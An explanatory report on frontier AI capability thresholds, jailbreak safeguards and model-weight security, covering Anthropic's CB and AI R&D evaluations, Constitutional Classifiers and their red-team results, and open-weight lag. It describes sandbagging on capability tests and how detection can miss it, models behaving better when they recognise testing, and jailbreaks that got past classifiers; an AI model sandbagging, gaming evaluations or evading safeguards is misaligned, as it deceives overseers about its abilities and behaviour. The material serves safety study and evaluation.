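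Later in 2026, Anthropic used the new labels CB-1, for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In May it had revised its threshold for novel weapons to fit the danger it had in mind more closely. The company treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Behold Mythos!*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that even on the lower threshold, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make known weapons.

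Anthropic's wording is firmer for Claude Mythos 5.1. It judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, which it describes as functionally replacing the rare experts on whom a novel weapon depends. It holds this view "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that most of the case rests on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help and judged the model's strategy, ideas and technical guidance to be lacking. These sessions are probably the best evidence available now that quick tests can no longer settle the question, but their results depend on who took part and how hard they tried.

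### Could a model replace a junior researcher?

The AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, raises a different difficulty because it describes a whole job, an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". To cross it, a model would have to stay competent over weeks of loosely defined work. Anthropic stressed that doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not be enough. If a model did cross it, the company would need a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals, in addition to the ASL-3 security already in place.

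Anthropic's automated tests consist of short tasks, so they could only show that a model was below this threshold, not that it had crossed it. Within a year, models were scoring too high for the tests to show even that. On one set of research problems, a score under 0.6 counted as strong evidence that a model was below the threshold. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 that November, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 in February 2026.

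As its tests became less able to show whether a model had crossed the AI research threshold, Anthropic relied on the judgment of its staff. In May 2025, none of four researchers thought that Claude Opus 4 could completely automate the work of a junior colleague. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that none of 18 participants, all among the model's heaviest users for coding, believed it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role. Anthropic added that the model had only just reached the scores at which the tests could no longer readily rule out that capability.

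For Opus 4.6, the staff survey became the main evidence. Anthropic asked sixteen employees whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that organises its work) had a better than even chance of making it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five and concluded that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as none out of sixteen.

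METR later examined this evidence, including the survey questions, which Anthropic had not published. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered that the model was below the threshold. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so the result would have been unanimously in favour of safety even if all sixteen people had seen a 45% chance. The survey's title and the heading above the key question might also have nudged staff towards low answers. Anthropic followed up only with the people who had given worrying answers. METR saw no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, though METR had only summaries of those conversations.

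METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests, and on the fact that the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. It thought that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish the conclusion. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of this review, and did not use it.)

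The staff's comments are more persuasive than the vote. They described a model that sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some human help, but that lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans and could not manage an ambiguous week-long project alone. Anthropic also found many real tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and an entry-level researcher would not have. These weaknesses are specific enough to check again in the next model. Even so, the company called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it highly likely that near-future models could cross the line.

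### Meeting the requirement without settling the question

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already reduced its reliance on such assessments. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write the safety case required at AI R&D-4 for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic calls these safety cases sabotage risk reports, where sabotage means actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the risk of sabotage is "very low but not negligible".

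This is a sensible way to resolve a dispute over a borderline case, because the company carries out the "then" without having to settle the "if". It was practical because ASL-3 security was already in place and the other requirement was a written argument. If the threshold had required a pause in training, the company could hardly have offered to pause for every new model just to avoid arguing about whether the model had crossed it.

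Two weeks after publishing that report, Anthropic changed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy to whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the speed at which AI capabilities improve. In April, Anthropic specified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities. It described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but the choice of reading affects whether Opus 4.6 had already reached the threshold. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median estimate was that the model doubled a person's productivity. METR points out that staff estimates of this kind are unreliable, but on the productivity reading they would have put Opus 4.6 at the threshold.

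The new definition is closer to the danger Anthropic fears: AI progress so fast that nobody can assess or manage its risks. METR had criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction. A threshold based on speed covers that case. But the speed of progress is hard to test before a release, because it shows up only over months and someone has to separate AI's contribution from the effects of more computing power and more staff.

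So far Anthropic has judged its models to be below the new threshold. It placed Mythos 5 well below its human engineers and on the expected trend, and it reports that METR's testing was consistent with this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that this model is also below the threshold, after considering whether it could substitute for research staff and whether AI had caused a dramatic acceleration.

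### Scores that may be too low

All of this assumes that a test reveals what a model can do. Claude Opus 4 scored lower on the set of research problems described above than the older Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating why, but noted that it had mainly tuned the prompts and settings for Sonnet 3.7.

Scaffolding can matter even more. On a task that asks a model to make a piece of AI software run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a best speedup of 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup, so whether the same model passes that 40-hour mark depends on the scaffold, which is separate from its training. The company took this as a sign that its current tools were holding the model back.

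Weak elicitation also undermines the one result that rule-out tests can deliver, which is reassurance when a model fails. In the invented example above, a dangerous model failed the test only 2% of the time. If poor prompting raises that to 30%, a model that fails has about an 8% chance of being dangerous instead of 0.6%.

The correction can go too far. On a set of difficult biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised its score to 0.81. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. But a team with its own laboratory might be able to try several answers, in which case the fair figure lies between the two.

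The model may also hold back on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's description of how it checked for this. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the company's dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate errors and signs that the model had considered either. A researcher then reviewed the suspicious ones. This kind of check can find sandbagging that leaves a trace in the text, but it would miss a model that gave plausible wrong answers without any visible sign of intent.

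Models can also recognise that they are being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents this awareness in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. This finding is about the model's behaviour rather than its abilities, so it matters less for the capability thresholds than for the sabotage risk reports, which depend on evidence about behaviour. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, that evidence will make it look somewhat better behaved than it is in real use.

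The testers also depend on the models they test. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this. It did not think the risk was significant with Opus 4.6, since it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own.

### Treating "cannot rule out" as "crossed"

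A natural response to this uncertainty is to apply the safeguards anyway, as Anthropic's rule requires. Nobody then has to wait for proof of danger, which might come only after an attack. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 supports this approach, because the company got its safeguards working before it knew that it needed them and had time to refine them. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it had put them in place alone and at reasonable cost. If Opus 4 was harmless, the safeguards wasted some money and computing power and blocked some questions from legitimate scientists.

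Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would help build agreement. When a model crossed a threshold, the company could show its evidence to other companies and to governments and ask them to require the same safeguards. It reports that this mostly did not happen. Precaution is a poor way to win such agreement, and Anthropic's own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

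The earlier arithmetic helps to explain why. A saturated test barely changes anyone's estimate. The reviewer who started at 20% ended at 20.5%, and a sceptic who started at 1% would end at about 1.03%. The first may well decide that safeguards are worthwhile, the second may reasonably decline them, and the test results give neither a reason to change their mind. A company can adopt safeguards once it has convinced itself, but to get a law passed or a competitor to follow, it has to convince people who start from the sceptic's position and would bear the burden.

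Precaution had some influence. Anthropic notes that some other companies have since introduced similar filters against biological weapons. But these filters cost little compared with the safeguards that higher thresholds would require, and a company can copy them without accepting that any model is dangerous. As safeguards become more expensive, it becomes harder to justify them to competitors, and eventually to the company's own management, by saying "we could not rule it out."

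## Jailbreak resistance: a required safeguard that nobody knows how to guarantee

Applying a safeguard early helps only if it works. In Karnofsky's example, a developer may release a dangerous model only where "a determined actor would reliably fail" to get weapons advice from it. He also described a check in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get dangerous help from the model and certifies the safeguards only if the team fails.

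Refusal training alone has not met this condition. Developers train a model on examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals, and it learns to refuse similar requests. The examples cannot cover every way of asking for the same thing, so an attacker can keep changing the request until one version works. A developer could train the model to refuse anything remotely similar, but it would then also refuse requests from chemists, doctors and students. Karnofsky points out that removing the dangerous knowledge is also difficult. All the relevant training data is hard to find, the model may get worse at ordinary chemistry and biology, and a developer who missed something would have to repeat an expensive training run.

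Refusal training alone can be a weak defense against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had no other protection, and 86% succeeded. An average attempt would succeed less often, because the researchers had kept only attempts that worked on a model without refusal training.

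### How the classifiers work

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, added separate AI models that monitor the conversation and can interrupt it. They call these models Constitutional Classifiers.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. Purifying a restricted chemical is on the first list, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the second.
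2. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers that cover both lists. Other models translate, reword and disguise them, so that the classifiers learn from many versions of each.
3. The researchers train two classifiers on these examples and on a large pool of harmless conversations. One classifier reads what the user sends, and the other reads what the model answers.
4. When a user sends a message, the input classifier can block it before the model replies.
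5. If the message gets through, the output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word). It estimates whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and if the score passes a set limit, the system stops the answer midway.

The developer chooses the limit. A lower limit stops more attacks but also more innocent conversations. Staff can cover a new danger by adding it to the constitution, generating new examples and retraining.

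### Two rounds of tests at Anthropic

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each successful method. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The participants knew how the system was built and could learn which of their answers had counted. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a possible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

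None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. One had seemed to, but only because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The researchers then built a practical version for chemical weapons only, which cut the success rate of the 5,681 jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. But the human testers who had failed to break the first version never attacked this one, so in early 2025 Anthropic had no usable system that had withstood human attack.

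Attackers later broke some practical versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks of a system with separate input and output classifiers, which took an average of 27 hours each to find. The attackers exploited the fact that the output classifier could not see the question. Anthropic's newer design judges the answer together with the question. To save computing power, a linear probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic first and passes only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

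| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Attempts | Serious breaches | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme, but other experts found some |
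| Linear probe first, then a larger one | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

A jailbreak counted as a serious breach if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it got answers to all eight. About 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system produced one serious breach. In a month-long trial on real traffic, that system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

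The cost savings and the drop in refusals are large and well measured. The gain in jailbreak resistance is less certain because testers found very few breaches. If the last system were as easy to breach as the first, testers would still have found a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

A breach can also be less useful than it sounds. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two of the jailbreaks. A weapon also takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues give an illustration in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting every answer is

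0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

This assumes that the steps are independent. It also assumes that the attacker cannot try again or find the missing answers elsewhere, so the real chance is probably higher.

### Accounts, monitoring and repair

Developers back up these filters with slower checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar pair of filters. A fast classifier checks the subject of each message, and a reasoning model judges the ones about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If a user keeps asking for forbidden help, OpenAI's software reviews the account more closely, and sometimes staff do too. The company can ban the user or make the model more cautious with them. Vetted researchers can apply for looser limits.

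These checks rely on the fact that an attacker usually needs many answers and leaves a record while getting them. OpenAI worries less about one bad answer than about a user who keeps coming back for help with each new problem. The checks are weaker against someone who spreads the work over several accounts, a threat OpenAI lists.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two layers misses one attack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one attack in 100 gets past both, but if they always miss the same attacks, one in ten still does. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the linear probe and the larger classifier were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, and that the probe and larger classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they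 are less likely to miss the same attacks.

The last layer is rapid repair. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The government acted because of a report that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could do everything in the report, so the jailbreak had exposed no special danger.

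OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to work around the clock to address new jailbreaks. This shortens the time a jailbreak remains usable if somebody reports it or monitoring detects it, but an attacker who wants to keep using one will not report it.

### Results from outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher at the institute, reports that its testers broke every system they tried. For some models, though, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models were barely harder to break than weaker ones, which suggests that the improvement came from deliberate work on safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI's review of two years of research also found that the institute could get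 around every system's safeguards, but that universal jailbreaks took longer to find.

Companies have used such findings to improve their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that one universal jailbreak found by government testers led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just fixing that one vulnerability.

UK AISI kept finding jailbreaks in 2026. In February, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, some within hours, according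 to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. These seemed to leave the model's hacking skill intact, so developers cannot count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks before release.

Claude Fable 5 has done better in the tests published so far. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 known jailbreaks still worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension in June cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covered 7,826 harmful requests and found that most automated attacks failed on both models. Fixed disguises hardly ever worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

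*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on all four, looking for a method that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. The estimate was under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and for xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every subject tested. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can therefore turn to another frontier model, so careful developers' safeguards protect the public only to the extent that the other models lack the same dangerous ability.

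OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused in 91.5% of OpenAI's jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that got substantial forbidden help from the model without making it less capable. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them. Those searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outside attackers don't have, and one part of the searches alone used about 200,000 GPU-hours.

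SecureBio ran a simpler test of whether Astra, with its safeguards on, refused the biology requests it should. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave some kind of answer to the rest, though not always a dangerous one. It also answered fewer harmless requests than Sol did, 95.3% compared with 99%.

### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose that testers make 3,000 independent attempts to break a model and all of them fail. The true chance of success may still be above zero. The highest chance *p* that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

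(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

At that rate, a million attempts would produce 1,000 successes. To show with the same confidence that a million attempts would produce no more than one success on average, testers would need about three million failures in a row.

Cunningham and colleagues counted far more attempts. One serious breach in 198,000 attempts suggests a rate of about five per million, with a 95% upper bound of about 24 per million. Even the upper bound sounds reassuring for a service on which most people never attempt a jailbreak.

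But the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, while real attackers learn from their failures and from one another. FAR.AI found that anyone could collect the building blocks of some working jailbreaks from public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes. On some models, an expert who refined the attacks could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Attackers also keep inventing methods after a test ends. AISI's automated technique, for example, appeared a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results.

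Sharing matters most, because somebody needs to find a universal jailbreak only once. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found one serious breach in 1,736 hours. If 1,000 people each tried for ten hours at the same rate, they would find about six, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − e^(−10,000/1,736) ≈ 99.7%.

A rate based on a single breach is very rough, but even at a fifth of that rate, the chance would be about 68%. After a breach, the number of successful jailbreaks depends on how many people learn the method and how quickly the developer fixes the vulnerability.

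Judging by these numbers alone would overstate the danger. Few people can make thousands of attempts before the developer bans them, and many who try are curious or want a bounty. A person who can break a model may also not know how to work in a laboratory. But the attacker in Karnofsky's example has perhaps $50,000 and six months, which would be enough for a jailbreak that cost $14,000 or took an expert seven hours. Jailbreaking the best-protected models may cost much more than $14,000, since FAR.AI showed only that its tools found no jailbreak for less.

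### Strong protection on a few subjects

Anthropic's strongest results all concern a short list of subjects, and widening the list leads to more wrongful refusals. The practical classifiers of 2025 refused an extra 0.38% of conversations when they covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

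Wrong refusals accumulate as a developer adds classifiers to cover more subjects. If ten classifiers each wrongly refused a different 0.38% of conversations, users would lose 3.8% of their conversations. At the 0.05% that Anthropic reported in 2026, they would lose 0.5%, so better classifiers let a developer cover more subjects with the same number of wrong refusals. These figures are averages, and some users would lose more. Sharma and colleagues note that wrong refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry, so a chemist would meet more of them than a novelist.

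Cybersecurity is especially awkward because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as breaking into a system to test its security, although security firms legitimately run such tests every day. It aims to allow harmless uses, such as installing software updates. Low-risk requests fall in between, and Anthropic deliberately blocks many of them as a safety margin, so that a disguised attack has further to go before it reaches anything dangerous. Fable 5 has a wider margin than earlier models. The classifier that stopped Amazon's technique also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

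Developers can ease this trade-off by loosening safeguards only for users they have vetted. Under its normal safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks in which a defender wants code that proves a vulnerability is real. With the access given to organisations in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Anthropic also restricts its less guarded Mythos models to approved organisations. The protection depends on the vetting and on nobody taking over a trusted account.

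For most other subjects, companies rely on refusal training and general monitoring. These cover far more kinds of harm than a specialised classifier, but refusal training is also the layer attackers have beaten most often. A company that follows its thresholds therefore puts its best protection on the subjects where it expects a catastrophe. If a serious danger arises in another subject, the company will rely on its weakest protection until it can train a new classifier.

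### A partial success or a lower standard

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, counts jailbreak resistance as a partial success of that policy. He thinks researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. The policy also gave busy departments a common goal. Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product, other staff had to handle complaints and exemption requests, and partner companies had to run the same classifiers on their own platforms. Without such a policy, he thinks, only some people would have made this a priority, and the protection would have been weak. He limits the claim to the few uses that the classifiers target, and is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

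His account of the cause has support. In January 2025, more than a year before he made this argument, Sharma and colleagues wrote that they had done the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy.

On a less generous reading of the same history, companies replaced the goal of reliably preventing misuse with that of making it harder. Anthropic now says that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant, and aims to make successful jailbreaks costly and laborious. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind. It wants finding them to take "considerable time and effort", and describes its protection against biological and chemical misuse as "meaningful friction". Under Karnofsky's test, a team certifies the safeguards only if it cannot break them. By that standard, GPT-5.6 failed every round that AISI ran before the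 launch. OpenAI fixed the reported weaknesses and released the model.

In fairness to Anthropic, its 2023 policy already listed maximum response times for jailbreaks among the ASL-3 measures, so the company never assumed it could prevent them all. Taken literally, Karnofsky's condition would also have kept every sufficiently dangerous model off the market until someone solved jailbreaking, which may have no complete solution. Whether that would have been right depends on how much harm a jailbroken model could do, which has been hard to establish with capability tests.

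If some jailbreaks are inevitable, a developer needs a way to decide which ones are serious. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

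The scale would help a company decide what to repair first, but like Amazon's threshold for uplift it has a moving baseline, so a breach rated serious today can be rated harmless once competitors' models catch up. A developer could avoid this by setting a fixed minimum for the effort a jailbreak must take. It could promise, for example, that independent experts with a stated budget and number of weeks will fail to find a universal jailbreak, and that it will withhold the model if they succeed.

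## Model theft and open-weight models: when the capability escapes the developer's safeguards

A developer can make jailbreaks difficult only for people who have to use its service. Its classifiers, account checks and bans run on its own computers, so they do not affect someone who has a copy of the weights.

Running a stolen model is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, but estimates that using a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It also reports that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. An attacker may not need to steal weights at all if another company releases an equally capable model for anyone to download.

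### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, logs of who had access |
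| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
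| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers |

A company cannot make up for a gap in one kind of defence by spending more on another. For example, excellent software security does not stop an employee who takes a bribe. The experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

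RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. There has been some progress since then, mostly in defining what SL5 requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets out a first version of the requirements, but it does not show that any developer can meet them. Anthropic still quoted RAND's judgement in February 2026, and by April it had launched research projects on reaching unprecedented security. Companies do not publish their security levels. A speaker guessed in the FAR.AI talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on SL4.

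### What ASL-3 security leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop much the same outside attackers as SL3. Under the company's October 2024 plans, staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would work through tools that gave them no direct access. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders.

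In May 2025, the month ASL-3 came into force, Anthropic changed a footnote to narrow the insider threats that the standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. But RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND includes them in its definition of SL3, so ASL-3 covers fewer insider threats than SL3 does.

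One can reasonably defend the change because ordinary insiders are still covered, the access controls make theft harder for everyone, and a narrow promise a company can keep is more useful than a broad one it cannot. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it was about to become binding, when the alternatives were to strengthen its security or delay the model.

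Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under its 2026 policy, Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 security whatever its competitors do, but now lists SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Besides competition, Anthropic's main argument for the change was that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, and it cited RAND's judgement of SL5 as an example.

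This argument works better for SL5 than for SL4. RAND warned that SL4 requires far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, but did not call it impossible, so the main obstacle seems to be those sacrifices. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how large they can be. Painter, METR's policy director, says that some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and that one person feared having to move a whole team of that size onto security.

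Companies also have too little reason to pay this cost themselves. Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its AI systems. That is an argument for public funding or a rule that binds every developer, neither of which a recommendation provides.

Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not keep the capability inside one company, because a competitor with the same know-how and enough computing power can train its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the techniques and know-how that improve AI models. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation.

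### How far open models are behind

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. They usually find the earliest closed model that performed as well as a given open model and count the months between their releases.

Sebastian Raschka made such an estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same firm's general index and shows that the lag peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024 and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

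Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises Epoch's estimates from its index that combines many benchmarks and its separate index for hacking. The British institute AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It also had them attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both hacking and general ability for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

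| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
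| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Estimates differ on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI found that they are, while CAISI found the opposite. The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the answers. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6 on a private software test, although the two were similar at hacking. Three months may therefore be too short an estimate for unfamiliar, practical work.

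AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports the most recent hacking result. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released the weights in November. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which AISI treats as the best closed model of June 2026. Anyone could therefore download this level of hacking ability about five months after it first appeared in a closed model.

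None of these estimates measures biology separately, so the lag at Anthropic's weapons thresholds could be longer or shorter.

### Promises and safeguards on open models

METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with a published framework does not include Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had signed the Seoul commitments to set thresholds. A company can release weights and still have thresholds. Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, is on the list.

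AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that, as a precaution, Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities before a planned release of the weights. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and cut the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). Reducing an ability is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after people download it, although further training might restore the ability. Even after the reduction, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

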